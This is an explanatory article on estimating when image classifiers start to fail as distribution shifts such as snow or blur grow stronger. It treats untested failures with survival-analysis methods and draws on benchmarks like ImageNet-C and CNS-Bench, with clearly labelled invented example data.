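# Estimating the failure thresholds of image classifiers under growing distribution shift, including models that never fail in testing

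## What a failure threshold is, and why some models have none on record

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "school bus" or "red fox". Developers usually measure its accuracy, the share of pictures it labels correctly, on test pictures that resemble the ones it learned from. In use, pictures often look different because of snow, fog, poor focus or sensor noise. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift. A classifier's failure threshold is the strength of the shift at which it starts to make errors, or starts to make too many for its purpose. To estimate the threshold, a tester strengthens the shift step by step and notes when the classifier fails. The threshold is harder to estimate if the test ends before that happens.

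The methods for such cases come from reliability theory, which NIST's handbook *Assessing Product Reliability* traces to nineteenth-century maritime and life insurers, who used it to set their prices. If an engineer runs a hundred fuel pumps for a month, some will still be running at the end, so their failure times are unknown. A classifier that never fails in an image test presents the same problem, with severity in place of time.

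### One photograph under growing snow

A classifier might correctly label a photograph of a school bus. A tester then makes five copies with increasing amounts of snow, from a light dusting on the first to enough to half bury the bus on the last, and runs the classifier on each. The correct label is "school bus" every time, but the classifier gives that label only for the first two copies.

A *nuisance* is a feature of an image that changes its appearance but not its correct label. The nuisance in this test is snow, and other examples are blur, noise and drawing style. The *severity level* is a number for the strength of the nuisance, with 0 for the unaltered image. The *highest tested level* is 5 in this test, and there are no observations beyond it. The *failure point* of an image for a given model is the lowest severity level at which the model misclassifies it. An image with no recorded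 failure up to the highest tested level is a *survivor*, and so is a model with no recorded failure in the whole test.

Real tests work this way. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to produce pictures under 14 nuisances, from heavy snow to tattoo style, at five severity levels. It defines a failure point for a single image in much the same way. Its opening example is snow, where one model might fail at every level and another only when snow hides most of the object. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), which introduced the widely used ImageNet-C test, also used five levels.

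The tester chooses where the scale stops. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) ran theirs from the original image to the point where a person can make out nothing, and found weaknesses that existing benchmarks had missed. There is a limit, though, because once the snow hides the bus completely, no one can read a correct label from the picture, and the snow is no longer a nuisance in the sense just given.

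### What the tester knows about a failure point

In the example, the classifier was right about the bus photograph at level 2 and wrong at level 3. Its failure point is therefore above 2 and no higher than 3, which statisticians write as (2, 3]. The tester can't narrow this down to 3 because the classifier may already have been wrong at an untested level such as 2.4. *From Risk Sets to Martingales* (2022) gives a medical example in which a patient tests negative at month 2 and positive at month 5, so the change happened in the interval (2, 5].

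Statisticians call an observation *censored* when it gives only partial information about a value. Wang, Li and Reddy (2017) note in *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* that the true value is unknown in all three kinds of censoring.

The bus is a case of *interval censoring*, in which the failure point lies between two neighbouring tested levels. Every failure recorded in a test on a grid of levels is interval-censored. SAS's *The RELIABILITY Procedure*, a manual for statistical software, calls such data "readout", "inspection" or "grouped" data when all the units share the same interval endpoints, as photographs do when the tester uses the same five levels for each.

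*Right censoring* occurs when a test ends before the failure occurs. A second photograph, of a fox, gets the correct label at all five levels, so its failure point is somewhere above 5. Units still working at the end of a fixed-length factory trial are also right-censored. NIST describes such a test, in which the engineer sets the duration beforehand and the number of failures is random. With images, the tester sets the top level beforehand but doesn't control how many photographs the model will label correctly at every level.

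*Left censoring* is the reverse: the failure point is at or below some level, and the tester cannot say by how much. This would happen if the tester skipped the original photographs, began at level 1, and found some already misclassified. Those might have gone wrong in the lightest flurry, or with no snow whatever. The usual remedy is to begin with the unaltered images and keep only those that the model gets right. (Some texts also call an interval left-censored when it starts at zero, as (0, 1] does. Where the tester has checked level 0, it is simpler to treat that interval like the others.)

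The remedy has a drawback, which *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (Hao and Floresca, 2026) shows. The paper tested medical vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, using only cases that a model had answered correctly and with little uncertainty on the clean image. One model, MedGemma, qualified on between 33.1% and 58.9% of the items, depending on the data set. The other two qualified on at most 2.0% and usually on none. All later measurements apply only to the qualifying cases, so a failure threshold computed this way does not indicate how often a model errs overall.

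Survivors are the easiest observations to mishandle. If the tester records the fox photograph's failure point as "5", the data will show an error at level 5, where the classifier was right. Recording it as "infinite" would mean that no amount of snow could ever produce an error, but the test did not go beyond level 5. Leaving out survivors like the fox is worse than either in one respect, because it removes exactly the images on which the model did best. The accurate entry is "above 5", so the statistical analysis has to handle entries of that form.

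### An invented data set

In this invented example, three models, A, B and C, each classify the same 100 photographs under snow at levels 1 to 5. All three classify every photograph correctly at level 0, and once a model misclassifies a photograph, it also misclassifies it at every higher level.

The counts of first failures give the *survival curve* S(s), which is the share of images that a model has classified correctly at every severity level up to and including s. Wang and colleagues define the survival function for time as S(t) = Pr(T > t), the probability that the event happens after time t. Here the event is the first error, and severity s replaces time t.

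| Severity level | A: first failures | A: S(s) | B: first failures | B: S(s) | C: first failures | C: S(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.90 | 2 | 0.98 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.80 | 3 | 0.95 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.65 | 10 | 0.85 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.65 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.40 | 35 | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Survivors | 40 | | 30 | | 100 | |

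*Invented data: 100 photographs, three models.*

Each row is simple subtraction. Model A loses 10 photographs at level 1, which leaves 90 of 100, then 10 more at level 2, which leaves 80, and so on down to 40. The table also gives the share of A's failure points in (2, 3], which is S(2) − S(3) = 0.80 − 0.65 = 0.15, or 15 photographs. *Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring* (2025) uses this difference as the probability of an interval-censored observation. For a survivor the matching quantity is S(5), so "above 5" is usable data even though it is not a number.

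Both shortcuts distort the results in the invented table. If the tester enters "5" for every survivor, S(5) becomes 0 for all three models, and C, which never made a mistake, appears to fail on every photograph at level 5. If the tester enters "infinite", the table implies that A would still recognise 40 of the photographs however heavy the snow became.

The rule that a failed photograph stays failed is a fairly strong simplification. Medical statisticians often make the same assumption. *Improved Non-parametric Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Arbitrarily Censored Survival Data* (2021) assumes that the event is irreversible, and gives death and the onset of chronic disease as examples. A misclassification can be reversed, and a classifier may well be wrong at level 3 and right again at level 4. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that glass blur, averaged over nine vision-language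 models, did the most harm at its lowest severity and the least at its highest. When accuracy on the same pictures rises with severity, some answers must have changed from wrong to right. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a related effect, in which strong corruption pushed some answers that had been wrong on the clean image towards the correct one, and attributes it to unstable predictions rather than real improvement.

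In the invented data, the rule means that a photograph classified correctly at levels 2 and 3 was not misclassified in between. It also makes S(s) equal to accuracy at level s. Without the rule, accuracy could be higher than S(s), because it would count photographs that had failed earlier and recovered.

### From single images to a whole model

Each threshold described so far applies to a single photograph. People who choose or approve a classifier mostly want a threshold for the whole model, so they must first set the minimum accuracy they can accept. The *model threshold* is the lowest level of shift at which the model's accuracy over a set of images falls below that minimum.

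Suppose three invented models, A, B and C, must meet an accuracy requirement of 75%. A has an accuracy of 0.80 at level 2 and 0.65 at level 3, so its model threshold is level 3. B still has 0.85 at level 3 but drops to 0.65 at level 4, so its threshold is level 4. C stays at 1.00 at every level tested and has no threshold on record. These thresholds are approximate, as they are for single images, because the models are tested only at fixed levels. A's accuracy crosses 75% somewhere between levels 2 and 3, but the tester can first detect this at level 3.

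A model's failure threshold is a poor guide to its result on any particular image. At level 3, where A no longer meets the requirement, it still classifies 65 of the 100 photographs correctly, and it classifies 40 of those correctly through level 5. It began misclassifying ten others at level 1. In their medical tests, Hao and Floresca record results for the model and for each case separately. The model's threshold is the first severity level at which its share of confident, correct answers is no better than a program would score by always naming the most common class. If the share never falls that low, they assign no threshold. Because the model may still classify some cases correctly at its threshold, they also record whether it is right, wrong or abstains on each case at every severity level.

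The model threshold also depends on the requirement, which is chosen for the application, independently of the snow. With a requirement of 90%, the invented models A and B have thresholds at levels 2 and 3. With a requirement of 40%, B's threshold is level 5, but A has none on record because it ends on exactly 0.40, which still meets the requirement. "No threshold on record" therefore means none up to a certain level and for a certain requirement, and it is best to state both.

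Real classifiers show the same three outcomes as the invented ones. Dünkel and colleagues list accuracies averaged over all their nuisances, at severities from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. If the requirement is 75%, CLIP-ResNet-50 first falls short at severity 2, with an accuracy of 0.74, and ResNet-50 at 2.5, with 0.72. The large version of DINOv2 still scores 0.86 at 2.5, so it has no model threshold, and most of the other classifiers in the list also finish above 75%. DINOv2 did get some images wrong as the shift grew, since its accuracy was 0.92 without any shift, so a model can have many image failure points and no model threshold.

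A model may have no failure threshold on record because the tester stopped too soon, or because the nuisance affects something the model doesn't rely on. The clearest example of the second cause comes from robots rather than classifiers. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) disturbed the hardware of simulated robot arms in eleven ways. Noise in the arm's reported position made no visible difference to the success rate, which was 0.931 at the third of five severity levels and 0.932 with nothing disturbed. They then corrupted that signal completely for one of the models, on one set of tasks, and its success rate stayed at 0.970. The model was probably finding the arm by camera and hardly using the reported position. The successes under noise would not have supported that conclusion without the extra experiment, and the invented model C has only a record of successes.

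Anyone who has to act on the invented table needs answers to three questions, one of which is where each model fails. For A and B, the table gives much of the answer, but it covers only five levels of shift, with gaps between them. For C, it shows only that the failures must lie beyond a certain level.

The counts are also uncertain. A different hundred photographs would have produced somewhat different counts, and a model with no failures in 100 may still have a failure rate above zero, though a statistician can place an upper bound on it. NIST describes a paradox in reliability analysis: the better a product is, the harder it is to collect the failures needed to prove its reliability. It considers a test in which 5 of 10 units fail more informative than one in which 2 of 1,000 fail. By that reasoning, the invented test provides a good deal of information about A, with 60 failures, and B,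 with 70, but the least about C, the model buyers would prefer.

C performs best at every level tested. B performs better than A from level 1 to level 4, but A performs better at level 5, so the choice between them depends on how often the camera will be used in the heaviest snow.

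## How severity is put on a scale, and which levels are tested

In a snow test, severity levels 1 to 5 are labels for settings of the program that draws the snow, such as the number of flakes. The choice of settings determines what a failure at "level 3" means and how much of the range from clear to unreadable photographs the test covers.

### Five settings per nuisance

The 2019 test ImageNet-C is the standard example. Its developers took the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and altered them with programs for noise, blur, weather and other nuisances. They ran each program at five strengths chosen in advance, which produced 250,000 test pictures per nuisance.

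Older classifiers lose most of their accuracy at level 5, while the best recent ones keep most of theirs. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, ran 36 models on ImageNet-C and reported the share of its original accuracy that each model lost at each level. ResNet-50, a widely used older design, classified 80.0% of the unaltered photographs correctly and lost 65.4% of that accuracy at level 5, leaving 27.7%. The same calculation gives the other entries in this table.

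| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.0 | 66.9 | 58.5 | 50.5 | 39.3 | 27.7 |
| CLIP-EVA02-L | 77.4 | 73.2 | 70.1 | 67.2 | 62.4 | 54.5 |
| Swin V2-L | 87.2 | 81.0 | 77.6 | 74.5 | 70.0 | 61.6 |
| BEiT-L | 87.2 | 83.2 | 80.3 | 78.0 | 73.6 | 65.1 |
| DINOv2-G | 86.7 | 83.8 | 81.4 | 79.9 | 76.6 | 70.2 |

*Accuracy on ImageNet-C in percent, averaged over its nuisances, calculated from the losses in Zimmerli and colleagues.*

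With a requirement of 75%, the model threshold is level 1 for ResNet-50 and level 5 for DINOv2-G. If the requirement drops to 70%, DINOv2-G has no recorded threshold because it meets the requirement at every level tested. Its successor, DINOv3, is probably more robust. *DINOv3* (2025) claims the best robustness on ImageNet-C among the models it compares, but gives one score for the whole test rather than one for each level.

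### Scales tied to what people can see

A parameter value is a poor measure of how much a picture has changed. Shen and colleagues give the example of a program that brightens photographs. The same setting makes objects harder to see in a bright photograph and easier to see in a dark one. Their alternative, visually-continuous corruption robustness (VCR), measures the severity of each altered picture separately. It uses Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the original's visual information remains, and defines severity as

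v = max(0, 1 − VIF).

An unaltered picture has v = 0, and at v = 1 all the visual information is gone.

Measured this way, ImageNet-C has large gaps. Shen and colleagues split the range from 0 to 1 into 40 equal bins and counted a bin as covered if it held at least 20 images. ImageNet-C covered 56% of the range for Gaussian blur and 33% for motion blur, and it had almost no Gaussian noise images below v = 0.5. Their own test sets, made by drawing parameter values at random, covered 97% of the range for both kinds of blur. The gaps also affected model comparisons. Two versions of the NoisyMix classifier had almost the same accuracy under ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise, but one was clearly better over the full range.

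The VCR score for accuracy is an average over all severities. If a(v) is the model's accuracy at severity v, the score is the area under that curve from v = 0 to v = 1. Two further metrics compare the model's curve with the curve for people:

- Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) = 1 − (area by which people lead the model) / (area under the human curve)
- Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) = (area by which the model leads people) / (area under the model's curve)

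An HMRI of 1 means the model is at least as accurate as people at every severity. An MRSI above 0 means it is more accurate than people at some severity. Under median blur, a standard ResNet-50 had a VCR score of 0.532, an HMRI of 0.635 and an MRSI of 0. Because the model was never more accurate than people, its HMRI is its VCR score divided by the human score, so the human score must be 0.532 / 0.635, or about 0.84.

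The human curves come from 7,718 online participants, who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Their accuracy fell slowly at first, then much faster past a turning point. None of the 21 models matched people over the full range of Gaussian noise, although three were more accurate than people above v = 0.85. The gap between models and people was widest for blur. People would presumably have done better with a longer look, so the curves probably underestimate what they can recognise. VCR doesn't cover geometric changes such as rotation, because VIF handles only changes to pixel values.

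Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used people's accuracy itself as the scale. They reanalysed a data set with 65 conditions, each of which is one level of one type of distortion, with four participants per condition. They converted each accuracy to log-odds and calculated

(mean for the distorted pictures − mean for the undistorted pictures) / standard deviation for the undistorted pictures.

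A more negative result means a harder condition. The third level of one distortion could be much harder for people than the third level of another. Difficulty on this scale was also a better explanation than distortion type for which errors people made. Only four participants saw each condition, so each condition's position on the scale is rough.

### What changes when the levels get new numbers

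Most severity scales are *ordinal*, meaning that the numbers give the order of the levels but not the distances between them. Level 4 has more snow than level 3, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 1 to 2. If each level has three times as many flakes as the one before, a tester could just as well label the levels in proportion to the number of flakes, as 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 instead of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. According to Shen and colleagues, the amount of noise also grows exponentially with the parameter in ImageNet-C's programs for shot noise and impulse noise.

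Relabeling the severity levels can reverse a comparison between two models. In the invented data for models A and B, each model's score is the highest level at which it still classified a photograph correctly, averaged over the 100 photographs. With the levels labeled 1 to 5, A scores 3.25 and B scores 3.73. With labels from 1 to 81, A scores 37.0 and B scores 35.9, so A is now ahead although neither model's answers have changed. A is still correct on more photographs at the top level, and the new labels give that level far more weight in the average.

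The labels also affect the shape of a curve. Model B loses 2, 3, 10, 20 and 35 photographs at successive levels, so its decline appears to accelerate. But per unit of the new scale it loses 2.0, 1.5, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6, so the decline appears to be levelling off.

Relabelling the levels does not change statistics that use only their order. The share of photographs still correct at a given level is the same under either set of labels, and so is the model threshold. Survival curves that cross still do so between the same two levels, and tests that compare models by the order of their failures give the same result. The probability that a failure point exceeds the severity met in use also stays the same, as long as the tester relabels those severities in the same way.

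Rescaling severity changes averages of failure points, including the restricted mean, which counts every failure point above a stated level as that level. The VCR score is such an average, so it depends on VIF being a sensible scale for severity. Rescaling also changes the slope of a fitted line and any prediction that extends a fitted curve past the highest tested level.

The same level can also mean different strengths for different nuisances, since "level 3" of blur and "level 3" of noise are settings of two unrelated programs. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal representation of images, tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, under two kinds of noise. CLIP's accuracy fell visibly from level 3 under Gaussian noise but only from level 4 under shot noise. CLIP may tolerate shot noise better, or the shot-noise settings may only be milder.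 Similarly, *VLM-RobustBench* reports the largest drop in accuracy over 42 nuisances at "low" severity, but the nuisance that causes it may have the strongest "low" setting. A threshold should therefore be reported with the name of the nuisance as well as the level, and preferably with the parameter value.

### Where the scale has to end

Snow that hides the bus completely is no longer a nuisance, so misclassifying the image is not a robustness failure. *SwordBench* leaves out level 5 of ImageNet-C because the target object is often no longer visible at that level.

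*SnapBench* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on a related task, searching a gallery for the item in a phone photograph. The photographs were damaged in 15 ways at three levels of severity. On average, the share of searches with a correct first result fell by 0.8 percentage points at level 1, 3.8 at level 2 and 11.2 at level 3. Some kinds of damage caused a gradual decline, while others made little difference until level 3, where performance collapsed.

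Annotators then looked at 750 of the level-3 photographs and recorded whether they could still identify the target. They could identify it in only 10% of the photographs altered by mosaics, watermarks, low light, downscaling or cropping, which had all caused performance to collapse. They could identify it in 95% of those altered by compression, motion blur or rotation, which had caused a gradual decline. The collapse therefore happened mostly because the photographs no longer contained the evidence any model would need, whereas the gradual decline was a real weakness of the systems.

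The shape of the decline seems insufficient to tell these cases apart, although Chen and colleagues suggest it is enough. Three levels give a very coarse curve, and its shape depends on how far apart the tester sets them. Chen and colleagues list overexposure as a gradual decline, but in one of their examples it completely washed out a cat's face and fur at level 3. Looking at the pictures is more reliable, and checking 50 per nuisance is not much work.

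The same check can show that a scale has not gone too far. Zimmerli and colleagues laid geometric patterns over photographs from ten classes at three opacities. At the highest opacity, six people still recognised 93% of the pictures they saw, while ResNet-50 classified 26% correctly. Since the objects were recognisable to people, nearly all of ResNet-50's errors count as robustness failures.

Human performance also sets an outer limit on severity. Xu and colleagues sorted their conditions into four groups by difficulty, and the hardest group turned out to contain exactly those in which people did no better than guessing among the 16 categories. People also agreed much less about which pictures they got wrong, as expected if they were guessing. This limit is generous, because just below it people do only slightly better than chance, so most of the pictures are unreadable to most of them. A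 tester who wants to count every error against the model would stop at a lower severity, where nearly everyone can still name the object.

The limit differs from one picture to the next, because the same snow hides a distant fox sooner than a bus in the foreground. It is therefore best to set it for each picture. If people can recognise the fox only up to level 4, its entry becomes "above 4" when the classifier is right up to that point, whatever happens at level 5. Pictures that people lose early are probably hard for classifiers too, so these shortened records are not a random selection. (Scales made with an image generator need a filter for a similar reason, because the generator can drop the object.)

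Some models still classify an image correctly when people can no longer recognize the object. These models may extract more from the picture, which is how Shen and colleagues explain the three models that beat people under heavy noise. But they may also be using other cues, such as the road under a school bus. In one of the searches that Chen and colleagues examined, a mosaic hid a car key, and the system matched the background instead. The search returned the wrong item, but in classification a familiar background can lead to the right label. When Zimmerli and colleagues showed models some objects against a plain black background, ResNet-50 misclassified 18% of the pictures it had previously got right, and DINOv2-G misclassified 8% of those it had got right. Some of those earlier correct answers probably depended on the background, although the cut-out pictures may also have differed from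 the models' training images in other ways.

A tester can check for this by removing the object and running the classifier on what is left. If the classifier still outputs "school bus" when only the road remains, its correct answers in the heaviest snow are not evidence that it can recognise the bus. *VLM-RobustBench* includes a more extreme control, in which a vision-language model receives the question but no image.

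### Whether an artificial scale predicts real shifts

Even a well-made scale of blur or brightness may have little to do with the image changes that occur in use. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) examined this with medical images in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*. They trained classifiers to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from one type of scanner, then measured how performance changed on real X-rays from another. They also tested a change in patient sex, and both changes together. For mammograms, they trained classifiers to grade breast density on images from one scanner and tested them on images from three others. The experiments used three model designs, each trained three times.

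The researchers then compared two ways of predicting the real change in performance. The first altered the original test images with simple programs that adjust gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur. The second used a generative model to produce *counterfactual* images, which redraw a patient's X-ray as another scanner might have recorded it while largely preserving the anatomy. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and real changes, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

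| Real shift | Counterfactual images | Best simple alteration | Counterfactual images: direction correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 0.93 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Recorded sex | 0.85 | about 0.47 | 83% |
| Scanner and sex | 0.95 | 0.44 | 100% |
| Mammography scanner | 0.69 | weaker | 96% |

*Correlations from Stammel and colleagues. The last column is the share of cases in which the predicted change had the same sign as the real one.*

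The comparison is less one-sided when measured by the size of the errors. For the shift to Philips X-ray scanners, predictions of average precision, a score from 0 to 1, were off by an average of 0.017 with counterfactual images and 0.041 to 0.045 with the simple alterations. For the opposite shift, blur did about as well as the counterfactual images (0.031 against 0.032), and for one of the mammography scanners every method was within 0.007. Stammel and colleagues give the correlations without significance tests because many of the data points share model designs and test images.

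The simple alterations were also limited because each had a single fixed strength. The researchers acknowledge that a weak alteration may show no effect, that a strong one may produce unrealistic images, and that the right strength probably varies with the data and the model. Another strength might have matched the real change better, but a tester could find it only by already knowing the real result. In one of the scanner shifts, performance improved on the new images, which the simple alterations failed to predict.

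Counterfactual images are a limited replacement. The generative model needed training images from the target scanners, though not the diagnoses. A change of scanner also has no levels, so the method predicts a change in performance, not a failure threshold. To estimate a threshold, the tester still needs a nuisance with levels, such as blur, and the result is a threshold for that nuisance. A classifier's threshold for blur is weak evidence about how it will perform on a new scanner.

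### Choosing the levels to test

The simplest plan is a fixed grid, in which the classifier is tested on every image at every level. The grid records any case where the classifier fails at one level but succeeds at a higher one. The number of runs grows with the number of levels, so intervals a third as wide require three times as many runs.

Bisection takes fewer runs than testing every level. Suppose a scale has 15 levels and the classifier is right at level 0. The tester starts at level 8, then moves to level 12 if the classifier is right or level 4 if it is wrong. Each run halves the remaining possibilities, so four runs per picture, instead of the 15 in a full grid, either locate the failure point between neighbouring levels or show that the classifier is still right at level 15.

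The saving depends on the assumption that a photograph, once misclassified, stays misclassified at every higher level. Suppose the classifier misclassifies a photograph at level 3, classifies it correctly from level 4 to level 11, and misclassifies it at every level from 12 up. Bisection tests levels 8, 12, 10 and 11 and places the failure point in (11, 12], although the lowest failure is at level 3. Bisection reports only failures it has observed, so it can miss an earlier failure and overstate the model's robustness, but it cannot report a failure point that is too low. Recoveries do happen, as in the earlier examples of glass blur and strong corruption, so it is sensible to run the full grid on a random sample of photographs and count how often the two methods disagree.

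The assumption is safer for a whole model, because new failures on some pictures usually outnumber recoveries on others. For all 36 models that Zimmerli and colleagues tested, average accuracy on ImageNet-C fell at every step from level 1 to level 5. A tester who needs only the model's threshold can therefore run the whole set of pictures at a middle level, compare the accuracy with the requirement, and move up or down from there. This search can go wrong for a single nuisance, such as glass blur.

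A third approach is to predict the results at untested levels. Nguyen, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Reliability of an Image Classifier under Image Distortion*, call a classifier "reliable" at a distortion level if its accuracy there is above a threshold the user sets. They measure accuracy at some levels, label each one "reliable" or "non-reliable", and train a second model, the distortion-classifier, to predict the labels of untested levels.

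One label is usually much more common than the other, so a distortion-classifier could score well by always predicting the common label, which would be useless for finding the boundary. Nguyen and colleagues rebalance the training data with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a function's values at untried points and the uncertainty of each estimate. Their method significantly outperformed several alternatives on six image data sets.

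Unlike bisection, this approach does not need accuracy to fall steadily with severity, since a predictor can in principle learn that a middle level is worse than a high one. But it predicts only a whole model's accuracy, not the failure points of individual images. Its labels are also estimates, so a tester should run the classifier at the levels on either side of a predicted threshold before relying on it.

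## Recording the first failure of each image

After choosing the levels, the tester runs the classifier on every image at every level, saves each answer, and then uses the saved answers to find each image's failure point. Saving every answer matters because classifiers sometimes get an image wrong at one level and right at the next. If the tester saved only the failure points, they couldn't tell how much these reversals affect the threshold.

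### A record for five photographs

This invented record covers one model and five photographs under snow. It is separate from the invented data for models A, B and C, in which a model that misclassifies a photograph never classifies it correctly again.

| Photograph | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Failure point | Last success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | above 5 | 5 |
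| Jeep | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | (3, 4] | 3 |
| Harp | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | (2, 3] | 4 |
| Canoe | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | (0, 1] | 5 |
| Lemon | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 0, or excluded | none |

*Invented data: ✓ is a correct label and ✗ an error, at severity levels 0 to 5.*

To find an image's failure point, the tester reads along its row and stops at the first error. The jeep's first error is at level 4, so its entry is (3, 4]. The fox's row has no errors, so the fox is a survivor and its entry is "above 5". A data file can hold these entries in two columns, one for the lower limit and one for the upper, which is left blank for survivors.

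The model gets the lemon wrong without any snow. The tester can record this as a failure at level 0, which suits a buyer who wants to know how often the model will be right in a given amount of snow. For a researcher who wants to know how much snow it takes to make the model misclassify an image it first got right, it is better to exclude the image. The two choices can give very different thresholds, so the tester has to state which one they used.

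If a tester comparing models excludes each model's own level-0 errors, the models are tested on different photographs. A weak model is left with mostly easy ones and may seem to tolerate more snow than a better model that is also tested on hard ones. The tester can avoid this by using only photographs that every model classifies correctly at level 0, although that set is smaller and easier than the original.

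### When a wrong answer turns right again

The classifier gets the harp wrong at level 3 but right at level 4, and it recovers twice on the canoe. Because of these recoveries, there are three ways to summarise the same record, and each gives a different threshold. The table leaves out the lemon and uses a requirement of 75%.

| Share of the four photographs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | First level below 75% |
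|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error so far, S(s) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Correct at this level (accuracy) | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Last success at this level or higher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 5 |

*Calculated from the invented record of five photographs, without the lemon.*

If the tester counts the lemon as a failure at level 0, the three thresholds become 1, 1 and 4. Accuracy then drops to 0.60 at level 1 and returns to 0.80 at level 2. The model threshold, which depends on accuracy, is level 1, even though the model meets the requirement again at level 2. A threshold is only the first level at which a model falls short, and the model may do better at higher levels.

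The last success is the summary that makes the model look most robust, and it is the hardest to defend. It gives the canoe the same value as the fox, although the model got the canoe wrong twice. A tester who works down from the top level and stops at the first correct answer will record the last success, perhaps without intending to.

Recoveries have several causes. A picture at a higher level may not be harder to classify, particularly if an image generator made it. Noise is random, so a classifier may get a borderline picture wrong with one pattern of noise and right with another, slightly stronger one. A classifier that can no longer recognize the object may give a default answer, which will be correct for some pictures.

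Adding levels to a test can lower the survival curve even when the model is the same, because each level is another chance for a random error to count as a first failure. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of misclassifying a photograph at each level, independently of the other levels. The probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, in a test with five levels, and 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or 77%, in a test with fourteen. Accuracy at each level doesn't depend on the number of levels. If a nuisance has a random component, the tester can reduce the effect of chance errors on first failures by running several random versions at each level and counting a failure only when the model misclassifies most of them.

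Recoveries also make the lower limit of each interval less certain. The harp's entry of (2, 3] means that the model made no error up to level 2, but the tester only knows this for levels 0, 1 and 2. If recoveries are possible, the model could have made an unseen error at level 1.5. The upper limit is still valid because the tester observed an error at level 3. The lower limit assumes that the model made no errors between the tested levels, and so does the fox's entry of "above 5".

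A test report should give the accuracy at every level alongside the failure points, as well as the number of images that recovered. If few images recovered, the survival curve and the accuracy curve will be nearly the same, and it will hardly matter which one is used.

### How CNS-Bench makes its pictures

Dünkel and colleagues presented CNS-Bench at ICCV, a computer vision conference, in October 2025. Its pictures come from Stable Diffusion 2.0, a diffusion model, which generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Asking such a model for a fox and then for a fox in heavy snow gives only two levels of snow, and the second picture may show a different fox in a different place.

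Dünkel and colleagues instead trained *sliders*. A slider is a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that the tester adds to the generator's own weights:

θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA

Here θ stands for the original weights, θ_LoRA for the adapter's weights and s for the severity. The adapter learns the difference between the descriptions "fox" and "fox in heavy snow". At s = 0 the generator is unchanged, and larger values add more snow. The tester keeps the starting noise the same while raising s, so the pictures show roughly the same scene. The adapter is off for the first quarter of the noise-removal steps because those steps fix the layout of the picture.

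Each slider works for one class and one nuisance, so 100 classes and 14 nuisances required 1,400 sliders. Training them took about 2,000 hours on graphics processors. Eight of the nuisances are styles, such as cartoon, painting and graffiti, and six are weather or airborne dirt, such as snow, fog and sandstorms. For every slider, the researchers generated pictures from 50 starting points at six severities, from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. This produced 420,000 pictures, of which 192,168 remained after filtering.

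The filtering is necessary because a slider at high strength can destroy the object. Dünkel and colleagues measured how often this happens in a labelled collection of snow and cartoon pictures. Of 2,966 pictures that showed the right class at severity 0, 2,906 still did at severity 1, 2,740 at 1.5 and 2,110 at 2.5, the top of the scale. By then, 29% had lost their class, and an unfiltered test would probably have recorded most of these as classifier failures.

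The filter makes four checks. Two compare the picture with a text description of the class, and two compare it with the unaltered picture. The filter removes a picture if at least two checks flag it. On the labelled pictures, it removed 88% of those that had lost their class and 12% of the good ones. An earlier method, which relied only on matching pictures to text with CLIP, removed 90% and 36%, respectively.

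A filter's false positive rate matters because the good pictures it removes tend to be the difficult ones, so a high rate makes classifiers look more robust than they are. ResNet-50's accuracy fell less on pictures filtered with the CLIP method than on pictures people had checked by hand, but with the new filter the two declines were similar. Seven people also looked at 300 random pictures from the finished benchmark, and three of the pictures (1%) didn't show the right class.

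CNS-Bench has exactly 32,028 pictures at each severity, because a series stays in the test only if all its pictures pass the filter. This keeps comparisons between severities fair, since each severity has the same scenes. However, one bad picture at severity 2.5 also removes five possibly good ones at lower severities, and the missing series may not be typical, which could bias the censoring.

The slider's severity setting is also only loosely related to what people see. Viewers could clearly identify the nuisance in 24% of pictures at severity 1, 49% at 1.5 and 84% at 2.5. Raising the slider by half a unit increased a CLIP-based measure of the nuisance in 73% of cases. In the other cases, the higher setting may have produced a picture with no more snow than before, although the CLIP measure is imperfect. A benchmark built this way will contain some recoveries even if the classifier behaves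 quite regularly.

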